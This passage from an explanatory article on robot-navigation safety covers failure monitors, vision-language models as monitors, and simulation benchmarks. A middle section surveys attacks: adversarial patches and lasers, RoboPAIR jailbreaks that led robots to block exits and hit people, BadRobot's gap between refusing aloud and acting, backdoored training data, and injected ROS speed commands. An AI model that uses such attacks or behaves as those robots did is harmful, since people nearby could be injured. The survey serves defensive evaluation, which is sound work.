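| Actual false-alarm rate | 13.0% | 8.0% |
| Failures with no alarm | 43.7% | 54.2% |
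| Median delay after leaving the route | 13 steps | 21 steps |

The false-alarm rates were higher than intended partly because the researchers set the threshold using buildings from the training data, so distribution shift in new buildings affected the monitor too. Conformal prediction similarly loses its guarantee when new cases don't resemble the recorded ones.

With 25 cm forward steps, a common length in these simulators, a robot could travel more than 3 m in 13 steps. That may be harmless in a wide corridor but not beside a staircase. The monitor missed nearly half the failures on R2R routes and more than half on RxR routes, so it cannot be the only safeguard.

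If a hospital robot made 50 trips a day that would all have succeeded, a 13% false-alarm rate would mean six or seven unnecessary calls a day to staff, who may start to dismiss them without looking. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the calls, but more failures would go undetected.

The response to an alarm can also cause failures. In *MOON*, the agent clears its memory after an alarm and follows a recovery policy. Among runs on R2R routes that had an alarm, this rescued 43.7% of those that would otherwise have failed but spoiled 44.7% of those that would otherwise have succeeded. Because most alarms were correct, the recovery rescued about 164 runs and spoiled about 68, raising the success rate over all 1,839 runs by about 5 percentage points. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that researchers should test a monitor together with the action it triggers, rather than judge it only by how well it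 predicts failure.

A robot among people might respond to an alarm by stopping and calling someone. A needless stop usually does less harm than a spoiled delivery, unless the robot stops under a fire door. But stopping helps only if the alarm comes early enough. *ReAP* scores lateness by dividing the time of the first alarm by the length of the run, and gives a missed failure the maximum score of 1. An average of 0.5 could therefore come from alarms halfway through every failed run, or from immediate alarms in half of them and none in the rest. The number of seconds between the alarm and contact would be more useful to a safety engineer.

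*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports how early a monitor warned of failures in a robot working with kitchen objects. In a task at a stove, the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. The alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. In the earlier braking example, a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s needs about 1.8 seconds to stop, so two seconds could be enough if the operator stopped the robot at or before the moment of contact.

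In a second task, with two cups, the monitor detected all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first. Those four attempts ended before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned to recognise. A navigation monitor could also miss failures near the start of a route if its training recordings contained few of them.

### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in words. It has learned from a far wider range of pictures than any one robot's policy, so it might be good at judging danger in an unfamiliar building. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called TouchSafeBench.

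The test clips came from 2,940 simulated episodes in which a four-legged robot shared a home with a person. Each of the two tasks used 450 short clips, and the models were given three moments from each clip. The first task was to classify the robot as safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. The second was to predict whether either kind of contact was about to happen. The simulator's contact signals provided the correct answers.

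The score is macro-F1. For each of the three answers, it combines the share of cases the model finds with how often the model is right when it gives that answer. It then averages the three results equally. GPT-5.5 scored best on present contact, with 56.2% using all four camera views. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best on imminent contact, with 51.2% using coloured depth images. A human expert with all four views scored 74.1% on present contact and 75.3% on imminent contact. The tests covered three models available by May 2026, and newer ones may do better.

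The models were worst at detecting contact with walls and furniture. On average, they recognised it in about 21% of clips, compared with 39% for contact with a person. In some cases, a wall filled the view of the camera on the robot's arm, but the model classed the robot's body as safe on the grounds that it was further back. In others, the model focused on a person and missed the furniture in the robot's path.

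False alarms were also common. Using colour images from all four cameras, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 74% of near misses, in which the robot and person came close but did not touch. The human expert did so in 22%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model trained for robotics, gave far fewer false alarms but was no better at recognising collisions overall. These rates come from small sets of near misses, and Wang, Xu and Huang advise against reading much into differences below about 20 percentage points.

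Even a correct answer might come too late. The clips of imminent contact with a person ended between 0.17 and 0.67 seconds before the collision. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.0 m/s², a robot warned 0.67 seconds ahead could avoid hitting a stationary person only if it was moving slower than about 0.74 m/s, even if the model answered instantly.

The team also tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a wheeled robot among people, filmed by a camera on a participant's head. When asked whether the robot was within 1 m of that person, the model answered correctly in 52% of 50 clips, about the same as guessing. Its answers were almost always consistent with its distance estimates, but those estimates were poor.

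A vision-language model may still be useful for less urgent tasks, such as recognising a sign that closes a corridor for cleaning, but it should not control braking for people. The safety-rated scanner is better suited to that because it measures distance directly and does not rely on the building resembling any training data.

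## What the research surveys cover: deliberate attacks and defences

A patterned sticker placed by an attacker can cause the same navigation error as a dirty lens. Research on such attacks has grown quickly. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists five attack papers from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 30 from the first seven and a half months of 2026, mostly on robots that use large language or vision models.

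Of the several surveys of this work, *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, by Wang, Hu and Mu, deals most directly with robot navigation. It covers the risks these robots face, how engineers can reduce them, and how to measure whether a robot is safe.

### Safety as resistance to disturbance

Wang, Hu and Mu divide attacks into physical and model-based. Physical attacks change the robot's surroundings, for example with a patterned patch or a laser. Model-based attacks target the navigation model through tampered training data or crafted instructions. The survey also records whether the attacker needs to know how the model works internally. This matters to a hospital because any visitor can stick a patch on a wall, but few will have a copy of the robot's neural network unless its developer published it.

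The survey matches defences to these two kinds of attack. Its tables list 16 papers on attacks but only six on defences, three of which are attack papers that also include tests of some protections. Much of the work on patches concerns image recognition in general, where the program doesn't have to steer or stop anything.

Wang, Hu and Mu define safety as resistance to disturbance, which they express in symbols. At each step, the robot receives an image V and picks a command c. An attacker adds a disturbance δ, so the robot receives V + δ and may pick a different command, c′, that takes it off its route. The definition assumes that the original command was right, so a disturbance that stopped a robot from driving into a glass door would count against the robot's safety.

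Wang, Hu and Mu give four common formulas for scoring a robot and write that a safe system should score as high as possible on all of them. One is the success rate, and another is the share of a task's conditions that the robot meets. The other two give less credit for a success if the robot took a longer route or more actions than necessary. The score for route length, known as SPL, is:

SPL = (1/M) · Σ s · d/max(d, p)

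Here M is the number of runs, s is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, d is the length of the shortest route and p is the length of the robot's actual route. A run succeeds if the target is in view and within 1.5 m. Suppose the shortest route to a ward is 20 m. A robot that goes 5 m out of its way to avoid a patient scores 20/25, or 0.8, while one that takes the shortest route scores 1 even if it knocks the patient's walking frame.

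None of the four formulas counts contacts, hard braking or falls, although the survey mentions that an attack could make a robot crash into something. Of the eight datasets in its table, five test navigation or planning ability and only three deal with attacks or physical danger.

### How other surveys divide the subject

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and sorts them into layers by what the robot can do. The layers run from perception through reasoning, planning and action to "agentic" systems, which also have memory and use software tools. Each added ability gives an attacker another target, and errors in perception can spread to everything that depends on it. A robot with memory, for example, might store one false report of a blocked corridor and avoid that corridor for weeks. The survey also covers motion sensors and satellite positioning,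 which Wang, Hu and Mu leave out. Its summary of threats includes collisions and injuries, but gives no speeds, forces or frequencies for them.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks and defences by whether they happen during training or in service. This shows a buyer who has to act, since only the developer can protect the training data, while the hospital controls who can talk to the robot. The survey also explains how a defence can cause harm by delaying the robot's commands. However, it sets out its theory for robots that handle objects, so its findings don't always carry over to robots moving through corridors.

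Liu and colleagues sort attacks by the first part of the system that the attacker corrupts, and distinguish 12 such entry points. This separates attacks that look alike, such as a patterned sticker and a printed notice telling the robot to turn left. The sticker corrupts the camera's data, while the notice leaves the data intact and the robot wrongly obeys it. A better camera might help with the sticker, but it wouldn't stop the robot from obeying the notice.

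The survey also counts how many papers deal with each part of the system. A paper can appear in several rows:

| Part of the system | Attack papers (of 58) | Defence papers (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Action commands and skills | 29 | 46 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Signs, screens and labels in the surroundings | 10 | 5 |
| Robot software, networks and cloud services | 6 | 2 |
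| Motion control and stopping | 5 | 18 |
| Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |

Liu and colleagues warn that these numbers show where researchers have worked, not how likely each attack is. The shortage of work on software and networks is still a concern for hospitals, where a robot may need the network to call a lift or open a door. The survey also leaves out most conventional robot security, so it largely excludes delivery robots that have a laser scanner and a map but no language model.

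*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the hardware and works up through the operating software and decision-making to cloud services. It includes contact-force limits and emergency stops, so it comes closest to addressing the physical harm that the other surveys mostly assume without examining. In a table comparing surveys, Feng and colleagues give their own full coverage in every column. They rate Wang, Hu and Mu as covering decision-making fully, sensors and motors partly, and robot software and cloud data not at all. The cloud data rating seems harsh, since Wang, Hu and Mu discuss attacks on household robots that train a shared model.

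### Altered objects and light

A neural network recognises objects from patterns it learned in training. An attacker can use a computer to design a pattern that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, then print it on a patch, a piece of clothing or an object. Projected light and lasers can have a similar effect without leaving anything behind. Feng and colleagues describe laser attacks that add false points to a robot's laser scanner readings or hide real obstacles from the scanner.

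Some attacks need no special pattern. Li, Yin and colleagues describe AARONS, in which an attacker moves objects the robot uses as landmarks, so that it gets lost. A cleaner rearranging chairs could accidentally cause the same error, so a hospital has reason to test for it even if it expects no attackers.

Li, Yin and colleagues also cite tests in which small patches in the camera's view lowered task success by up to 100%, both in simulation and in physical trials. Typical losses may be much smaller. A lower success rate also doesn't show whether the robot stopped, went off course or hit something.

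### Misleading signs and instructions

A jailbreak is wording that gets past the rules a language model usually has against harmful requests. Li, Yin and colleagues report that RoboPAIR, a program that searches for such wording automatically, succeeded in 100% of its tests on two mobile robots, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a four-legged Unitree Go2. The dangerous actions it produced included blocking emergency exits and deliberately colliding with people. Liu and colleagues list RoboPAIR as tested in simulation and on real robots.

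This is the clearest evidence in these surveys that words alone can make a mobile robot dangerous. But the Jackal used GPT-4o and the Go2 used GPT-3.5, and newer models have since surpassed both, so the 100% figure may not hold for a robot on sale today. The evidence is weaker for robots that follow written directions, because Liu and colleagues list only simulated tests for BadNAVer and PINA, two attacks designed for such robots.

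A harmful reply from the language model doesn't always lead to harmful movement, because the robot may lack the skill or an obstacle may be in the way. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring an attack's success separately for plans and movements. If an attack changes the plan in 60 of 100 runs, but the robot carries out the attacker's aim in only 15, the success rate is 60% for planning and 15% for execution. A robot may also refuse a request aloud while carrying it out. Li, Yin and colleagues describe BadRobot, an attack that exploits this mismatch between a model's words and actions.

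### Tampered training data and robot software

An attacker who can alter the training data may plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the robot's behaviour when it encounters a trigger, such as a phrase or an ordinary-looking object. The robot works normally without the trigger, so it can pass a hospital's acceptance tests however many deliveries the staff observe. Liu and colleagues list a test of one such attack, TrojanRobot, on a real robot, but that robot handled objects and did not navigate.

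Robots in private homes may be open to another kind of attack if they learn together. In federated learning, each robot trains on its own household's data and sends only the resulting changes to a shared model. This protects privacy but also hides the data from anyone who might notice tampering. Wang, Hu and Mu cite work showing that a malicious participant could gain control of the shared model under certain conditions. One robot's owner could then affect robots in other people's homes.

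An attacker can also bypass the navigation policy. Many robots use ROS, the Robot Operating System, to pass messages between their programs. Feng and colleagues give the example of an unauthorised program that joins this exchange and sends its own speed commands. A safety filter won't check those commands if they enter the system after the filter.

### Looking again and cross-checking sensors

A misleading pattern may work only from certain angles. Wang, Hu and Mu describe Embodied Active Defense, in which the robot moves and looks again before deciding what it has seen. A second look may still fail, because other researchers have designed patches that work from several viewpoints. Wang, Hu and Mu also note that attacks that use objects as triggers become less effective as the viewpoint changes, which suggests that looking again is worth doing where there is room. The main drawback of this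 defence around people is that the robot has to move while it is still unsure what is in front of it.

Cross-checking compares readings from sensors that work in different ways. Suppose a robot appears from its camera images to have suddenly sped up, but its motion sensor has measured no acceleration. Feng and colleagues recommend that a monitor flag the conflict. The robot can then ignore the suspect sensor and switch to a safe fallback.

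Using redundant sensors to limit the effect of an attack works only if enough of them are still reliable. If three independent estimates put the robot 10.0, 10.1 and 14.0 m along a corridor, taking the middle value, 10.1 m, limits the effect of the one false reading. If an attacker has shifted two of the estimates to 14.0 m, the middle value is also 14.0 m, which is wrong.

Small errors are harder to detect. To allow for wheel slip, a monitor might ignore disagreements of up to 2 cm per metre travelled. An attacker who stayed just below that limit could shift the position estimate by almost a metre over a 50 m corridor, which is dangerous near a staircase. Small changes to a robot's movements build up in a similar way in SilentDrift, an attack that Liu and colleagues list as tested in simulation.

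### Screening instructions

Many proposed defences put a second model between the user and the robot to reject dangerous requests. The robot's own model is often poor at rejecting them. Li, Yin and colleagues report that, on the 750 household tasks of SafeAgentBench, the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of explicitly hazardous requests. The benchmark tests planning rather than navigation, but a robot that accepts a request to put bread on a lit stove may be just as likely to accept one to take a trolley down a closed corridor.

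Looking for harmful words won't solve the problem, because an instruction such as "turn left" is harmless in itself. Liu and colleagues argue that the robot should also record who sent an instruction and what that person or device is allowed to change. The robot could then use a notice on the wall to learn that a corridor is closed, but not to change its destination. This seems more promising than listing every dangerous sentence, and a hospital could use its existing staff accounts to do it.

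A second model may also share the first one's weaknesses. If both receive the same false map, both can rate a dangerous route as safe. Monitors that use large models are slow, too. Li, Yin and colleagues estimate that they make about one check per second, compared with about 100 for simple geometric checks. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels a metre between the slower checks and a centimetre between the faster ones, which is another reason not to let a large model control braking.

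Defences can also stop the robot too often. A screen that refused every instruction would block every attack of this kind, but the robot would deliver no medicine. Liu and colleagues therefore want researchers to report false stops and missed deliveries alongside the fall in successful attacks.

### Certified bounds

Some defences come with a proof that no patch below a certain size can change the answer. One method limits how much of the image each part of a neural network can use, so a small patch affects only a few parts. In a simplified version, 100 parts vote on whether there is a doorway ahead, and a patch can reach at most 12 of them. If the vote is 70 to 30, the attacker can shift it to 58 to 42 at most, which leaves the answer unchanged. If the vote is 60 to 40, the attacker can reverse the result, so there is no guarantee for that image.

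The guarantee covers only patches up to the assumed size, and it doesn't show that the original answer was correct. It also applies to only one image at a time, but Liu and colleagues point out that a robot's risk depends on its whole path, since a small error in one step changes what the camera sees in the next. Wang, Hu and Mu found no systematic way to verify embodied navigation and leave such bounds to future research.

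### Protecting the software and the model

Secure boot is a more established protection. As the robot starts up, each program checks a digital signature on the next before running it, so altered software won't load. Feng and colleagues note that a robot usually loads its neural network after this process has finished, so the network needs a separate check. A valid signature shows only that nobody changed the network after the developer signed it, so it doesn't rule out that the developer trained the network on tampered data.

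Signed messages can stop an unknown program from sending speed commands, but only if the operator keeps the keys safe and sets the system up correctly. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that ROS 2, the newer version of ROS, can remain open to attack through its keys and configuration even when its security features are on.

### What an independent stop circuit can prevent

The safety scanner's separate stop circuit works in the same way whether a sticker, a false instruction or a backdoor sent the robot towards someone. Its value depends on what the attacker makes the robot do:

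| Result of the attack | Does an independent stop prevent the harm? |
|---|---|
| The robot drives at a person or a wall | Usually, if the scanner detects them in time |
| The robot exceeds its normal speed | Only if the protective field lengthens or a separate device limits the speed |
| The robot heads for a descending staircase | Only if a sensor in the circuit checks the floor ahead |
| The robot takes medicine to the wrong ward | No |
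| The robot stands in an exit or refuses to move | No, and the circuit may keep it there |

In the earlier braking example, a protective field of 1.58 m was just long enough for the robot to stop from 1.5 m/s. If compromised software drives that robot at 2 m/s with the same field, it hits a stationary person at about 1.4 m/s. The speed measurement and the choice of field therefore need to be as independent of the main computer as the stop function.

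Feng and colleagues recommend that stopping functions keep working even if an attacker controls the main computer. They also warn that attackers can target stop systems that use software or radio. The humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested stops when it loses its radio link, so anyone who could jam the signal could halt it. Stopping is much better than continuing to walk, but an outsider could use it to block a corridor. The safety scanner's performance level doesn't cover attacks in which someone aims a laser at the scanner itself.

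An attacker may also aim to stop a robot, which is especially dangerous if the robot is standing in a fire exit. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that freeze a robot or use its safety rules to make it stop repeatedly. They list one such attack, from *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, as tested on a real robot.

If a robot blocks an exit, its protective field could make the problem worse. People who gather around the robot enter the field and prevent it from driving away, even after an operator has regained control. Staff should therefore practise moving the robot by hand before there is a fire.

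## Testing in simulation

Most published scores for learned navigation policies come from simulators. Their value as evidence of safety depends on what the simulator does when the robot hits something, whether the test counts that contact, and how realistically the simulated people behave.

### Success rate and SPL

The success rate is the share of test runs in which the robot reaches its goal. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) recommended counting a run only if the robot signals that it has arrived, so that it gets no credit for passing the goal by chance. They also recommended measuring the remaining distance along the shortest route the robot can drive, because a robot on the wrong side of a wall may be 1 m from its goal in a straight line but 20 m away by that route.

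Their default limit is twice the robot's width, or 0.4 m for a robot 0.2 m wide. The limit for robots that follow written directions is usually 3 m, which is much more lenient. Researchers sometimes add an "oracle" success rate. Wang and colleagues explain that it counts every run in which the robot came close enough to the goal at any point. If this rate is much higher than the ordinary success rate, the robot often finds its goal but doesn't stop there.

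Anderson and colleagues mainly recommended success weighted by path length (SPL), the score described earlier that gives less credit for a longer route. If the shortest route round a corner is 10 m, a robot that scrapes along the wall and drives 10 m scores 1, while one that keeps half a metre from the wall and drives 11 m scores 0.91.

*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that success weighted by path length (SPL) encourages tight turns around obstacles, even when a wider turn would be faster. According to *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), SPL also penalises a given detour less on long routes. A 1 m detour around a patient lowers the score to 0.83 on a 5 m route but only to 0.98 on a 50 m route. Anderson and colleagues, who proposed SPL, suggested counting contacts with obstacles, but only as an optional extra.

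### How often successful runs include contact

Pham, Luong and Le (2026) introduced VLN-SAFE, a benchmark that counts these contacts, in *Successful but Unsafe*. They ran six published agents on 1,839 routes from R2R-CE, in buildings where the agents had not trained. R2R-CE is a version of the Room-to-Room collection in which the agent moves in small steps instead of jumping between fixed viewpoints. A run succeeded if the agent stopped within 3 m of its goal, measured along the floor.

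The simulator stores a navigation mesh, which is a map of the floor area where the agent's cylindrical body fits. VLN-SAFE records a contact when the edge of this mesh shortens a forward step. A shortfall of about 0.02 mm in a 25 cm step is enough, so a light graze counts the same as driving straight into a wall.

When a simulated agent hits an obstacle, its movement depends on a setting in the simulator. With sliding, the usual choice in published tests, the agent moves along the edge of the obstacle, while with blocking it stays roughly where it was. For example, if an agent touching a wall tries to drive 25 cm forward at 60° to the wall, sliding carries it 12.5 cm along the wall and blocking leaves it in place.

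The table shows the results for both settings. The last column gives the share of all runs with sliding on that succeeded without any contact.

| Agent | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Successes with contact, sliding | Successful and contact-free, sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% | 29.2% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% | 37.7% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 34.0% |
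| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% | 34.4% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% | 17.8% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% | 12.9% |

ETP-R1 succeeded in 64.6% of its 1,839 runs, or about 1,188. It touched something in 41.7% of those successes, or about 495, so it reached its goal without contact in about 693 runs, or 37.7% of the total. OmniNav had the highest success rate but ranked fourth by contact-free successes. A hospital that chose an agent by success rate alone would therefore pick the one that touched things most often on its way to the goal.

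Some of these contacts would be harmless, because the test counts even the lightest graze. But they were seldom isolated. ETP-R1's successful runs with contact averaged five shortened steps each. The first contact typically came between a third and half of the way through the run, so the contacts did not mainly come from nudging furniture near the goal.

An overall collision rate would not show this. Depending on the agent, between 58% and 99% of shortened steps came in failed runs, often because the agent kept pushing against the same obstacle. Pham and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of successful runs that include contact.

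Blocking lowered the success rate by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, mostly because agents got stuck. The share of runs with at least five forward commands in a row that barely moved the agent rose from 4–6% with sliding to 43–71% with blocking. On 1,223 routes from RxR-CE, which has longer directions and routes, blocking cut ETP-R1's success rate from 64.4% to 24.9%.

Neither setting is realistic. A robot that touches a wall at an angle may scrape along it, stall or trigger its bumper, and a well-designed one would back away instead of pushing until its time ran out. The blocking results therefore don't predict a real robot's success rate. Blocking is still the better setting for a safety test, because the agent gains nothing from driving into a wall. In Pham and colleagues' survey, only three of the papers with standard results of this kind stated which setting they used.

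The measured contact rate also depends on how contact is detected. Some programs infer a collision when the agent fails to move. If the simulator lets agents slide along walls, an agent usually still moves after touching one, so this method classed 78% to 88% of the runs with contact as contact-free. It would have detected contact in 6.4% of ETP-R1's successful runs instead of 41.7%.

### The collision guard

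Pham and colleagues looked for a way to prevent these contacts without retraining the agents. They first tested which information could predict a contact within the next three steps, using a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On R2R-CE, the agents' confidence scored 0.30 to 0.67, while clearance measured from depth images scored 0.76 to 0.83. A record of where the agent had already been blocked scored 0.86 to 0.98, although it cannot predict the first contact in a new spot.

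Choosing the agent's second-best option would rarely have helped. In at most 4% of the risky decisions on R2R-CE was there a safe alternative that the agent rated almost as highly. Pham and colleagues therefore built a guard that overrides the agent's movement commands, much like the safety filters described earlier. It checks only forward steps and works as follows:

1. If an earlier forward step from the same position and heading moved the agent less than 1 cm, the guard blocks the new one.
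2. Otherwise, it uses the current depth images to calculate how much room the agent would have at the end of the step, and blocks the step if the clearance is under 5 cm.
3. After blocking a step, it carries out any stop command the agent has already queued. If there is none, it checks headings at 15° intervals, up to 90° to either side, and chooses the smallest turn that leaves a clear path for two steps.
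4. The agent turns and takes one step, which the guard also checks, and then the original policy takes over again. If no heading is clear, the agent turns towards the most open space and doesn't step forward.

Once the guard has blocked three steps in a row or 12 in one run, it lets steps through despite a depth warning, so that false alarms don't trap the agent. The guard therefore cannot guarantee that the agent avoids collisions.

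With blocking on, the guard removed 62% to 98% of the shortened steps on R2R-CE and raised the success rates of the five agents tested by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from runs in which the agent would otherwise have got stuck. With sliding on, success rates barely changed, but the share of runs that succeeded without contact rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points, with the largest rise in ETP-R1, from 37.7% to 50.1%.

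The guard did not always reduce the number of separate contacts. OmniNav had 3.4 per run without the guard and 6.3 with it, because the guard split long pushes against one obstacle into several short touches and the agent also travelled further. For a robot among people, several touches in different places could be worse than one long push against a cupboard, so a safety engineer would need both counts.

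Tests of different versions of the guard on ETP-R1, with blocking on, show what each part contributes:

| Version | Success | Successful and contact-free | Shortened steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 50.5% | 29.1% | 18.1 |
| Full guard | 57.4% | 39.2% | 3.2 |
| Memory of blocked steps only | 57.6% | 29.1% | 4.4 |
| Depth check only | 52.9% | 39.2% | 13.2 |
| Depth images from eight steps | 55.2% | 44.1% | 2.1 |
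| Clearance of 10 cm instead of 5 cm | 59.1% | 47.0% | 2.3 |
| Perfect knowledge of the mesh | 62.6% | 61.3% | 0.2 |

The memory of blocked steps accounts for nearly all of the gain in success, because it frees stuck agents. The added contact-free successes come from the depth check, since the guard records an obstacle only after the agent has touched it. A 10 cm margin would have worked better than the 5 cm used, but the team chose the margin before the evaluation, which makes the main results more trustworthy. With perfect knowledge of the mesh, almost every success was contact-free, so better sensing would help more than a better escape manoeuvre.

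Pham and colleagues acknowledge that VLN-SAFE does not measure force, speed or damage, has no moving people, and misses any object that isn't part of the mesh. They have not tested the guard on a physical robot. The guard also needs depth readings in every direction, which the simulator supplied from a ring of 12 virtual cameras. Noisy depth readings severely impaired two of the agents in NavTrust, and they could make this guard block safe steps or miss obstacles.

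### Does simulation predict reality?

Researchers had known about the problem with sliding for years. For *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues scanned a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory room and recreated it in the same simulator, Habitat. They tested nine navigation policies on a small wheeled robot, LoCoBot, and on its simulated counterpart. Each policy attempted five routes three times in each of three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones.

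The correlation between the policies' simulated and real scores measured how well the simulator predicted reality. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores form a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and a correlation near 0 means a better score in simulation barely predicts a better score on the real robot. With the simulator settings from a 2019 research competition, the correlation for success was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely.

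The main cause was that policies had learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them, which shortened their paths in the simulator. The simulator measured each slide as a straight line, so a path could appear to cut through a wall. The real robot could not slide this way because its bumper stopped it on contact.

Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlation for success to 0.844 and the correlation for SPL from 0.603 to 0.875. The simulated tests took less than a minute, compared with 40.5 hours for the real ones.

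The higher figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the team chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same room. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) adds that the room was very simple, with large boxes, an even floor and no doors. Even with the best settings, the simulator put 5 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL.

Scores in simulation and on the real robot can also be highly correlated without being equal. If every policy succeeded half as often on the real robot as in simulation, the correlation would be 1. Simulation can therefore help an engineer choose between two policies without predicting how often either would succeed in a hospital. Kadian and colleagues compared success and SPL, so their results don't show whether a simulator can predict how often a robot hits things.

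### Measuring behaviour around people

Tests with simulated people need to measure more than collisions, because a robot can frighten someone or make them stumble without touching them. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis et al., 2023) recommends a set of measures that includes collisions with people, the smallest distance to a person, personal-space compliance and time to collision.

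Personal-space compliance is usually the share of a run in which the robot stays at least 0.5 m from everyone. Time to collision is how long the robot would take to hit someone if both kept their current speed and direction, and researchers report the lowest value in each run.

Time to collision and the personal-space score can disagree. Suppose a robot drives at 1.5 m/s towards someone standing still and swerves when the gap is 0.6 m. It never comes within 0.5 m, so its personal-space score is perfect. But its time to collision falls to 0.4 seconds, and the robot in the earlier braking example needs 1.8 seconds to stop from that speed. If the swerve failed, the robot would hit the person. Time to collision therefore warns of physical danger better, though it misses a robot that brushes past someone at speed on a parallel path.

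Metrics with similar names can also have different definitions. In *SONG* (2026), personal-space compliance is the share of time steps in which the robot is at least 0.5 m from the nearest person. In *FLUX* (2026), "social compliance" is the share of time the robot spends within 1.2 m of a person. A robot that always stayed 2 m from people would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. *FLUX* also counts every approach to within 0.45 m as a "collision", whereas *SONG* counts contacts and separates those with people from those with obstacles.

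Researchers also differ over which runs to include when calculating social measures. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) uses only successful runs, because it already reports collisions separately. This can favour an unsafe robot, since one that crashes in every crowded corridor and succeeds only in uncrowded ones will have a high average distance from people.

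Counting the runs in which a robot gets too close to people can also hide how long it stays there. *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation* (2026) compares two versions of a planner among 4 to 16 simulated pedestrians. The version that treated people as ordinary obstacles entered someone's personal space in all 59 usable runs, for a total of 928 seconds. The version that took personal space into account entered it in 32 of 60 runs, for a total of 110 seconds.

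Francis and colleagues advise researchers to state the thresholds they use and to report the spread of results as well as the average. The spread matters for safety because a robot whose closest distance to people is 1 m in every run has the same average as one that stays 2 m away in half its runs and touches someone in the other half. They also recommend using simulation to reject bad policies before trying them on a robot, and surveying real people to judge how comfortable the robot's behaviour is.

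### A benchmark with people in the building

*HA-VLN 2.0* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added 910 animated people to 90 simulated buildings. The people talk in groups, climb stairs and walk about, and the agent's written directions mention them. The simulator detects a collision when the agent and a person are closer than their two radii combined, and then undoes the agent's move.

An agent called BEVBert succeeded on 37% of the ordinary routes but on only 15% of those with people. The directions for the routes with people were also about four times as long, so the people were not the only cause of the difference. In a more direct comparison, researchers replaced the people with plain cylinders. BEVBert's success rate rose from 15% to 19%, and its collision rate, which the paper describes as the proportion of socially inappropriate interactions, fell from 0.56 to 0.35.

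Training with simulated people raised BEVBert's success rate from 15% to 21% but left its collision rate almost unchanged, at 0.55. Similarly, better navigation did not reduce contact in the VLN-SAFE results.

Dong and colleagues also varied the length of the agent's steps while checking for collisions only at the end of each one:

| Step length | Success | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 22% | 0.54 |
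| 0.25 m | 21% | 0.55 |
| 0.40 m | 25% | 0.44 |
| 1.00 m | 26% | 0.26 |

Step length, like sliding, is a simulator setting that can make a dangerous agent look good. The agent seems much safer with longer steps, but a 1 m step can carry it through a person without the simulator detecting a collision. When the team checked for collisions every 25 cm along each 1 m step, the success rate dropped almost to zero.

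### Do simulated pedestrians react as people do?

The simulated people in HA-VLN 2.0 follow prepared movement sequences, so they don't step aside for the robot. This can make the test too harsh, because a collision may count against the robot even when a simulated person walks into it. Other simulators use pedestrians that react, often by following the reciprocal avoidance rule described earlier. Tests with them can be too lenient, because real people don't always do their share of the avoiding.

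*PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much assumptions about people's responses to a robot matter. The team gave a language model 600 invented personal profiles and asked it how each person would respond to a robot in eight situations. A fixed formula turned the answers into settings such as walking speed, preferred distance and reaction time. The team then ran three robot controllers through the same 312 encounters with each of eight populations, a total of 7,488 runs. One controller avoided people only when a conflict was close, one gave way early, and one shared the avoidance with the person.

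In one experiment, the team kept the same 202 profiles, changed only how hurried the people were, and checked for each kind of encounter whether this changed which of two controllers did better. The order reversed in 8.6% of comparisons when they judged the controllers by the robot's travel time, and in 22.4% when they judged them by how long the robot delayed pedestrians. A hospital could therefore choose the wrong controller for its emergency department if it relied on tests in which nobody was in a hurry.

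The study doesn't establish how real people behave. Tan and colleagues did not fit their formula to observations, although the speeds and distances it produces overlap with recorded ones. Every simulated pedestrian also responds to the robot once it is near and a reaction time has passed, so the test leaves out people who never notice it.

Real people also change their behaviour as they get used to a robot. Francis and colleagues report that robots with a good safety record around their developers later collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without realising it, to keep out of the way. If engineers adjust simulated pedestrians to match their own colleagues, those pedestrians could also avoid the robot more than visitors would. Simulated pedestrians are therefore better for finding faults than for showing that a robot is safe, and Francis and colleagues likewise conclude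 that simulation cannot replace real-world tests.

An engineer could test each policy twice, once with pedestrians who cooperate and once with pedestrians who ignore the robot. If the robot often collides with the second group, its policy relies on people to get out of the way.

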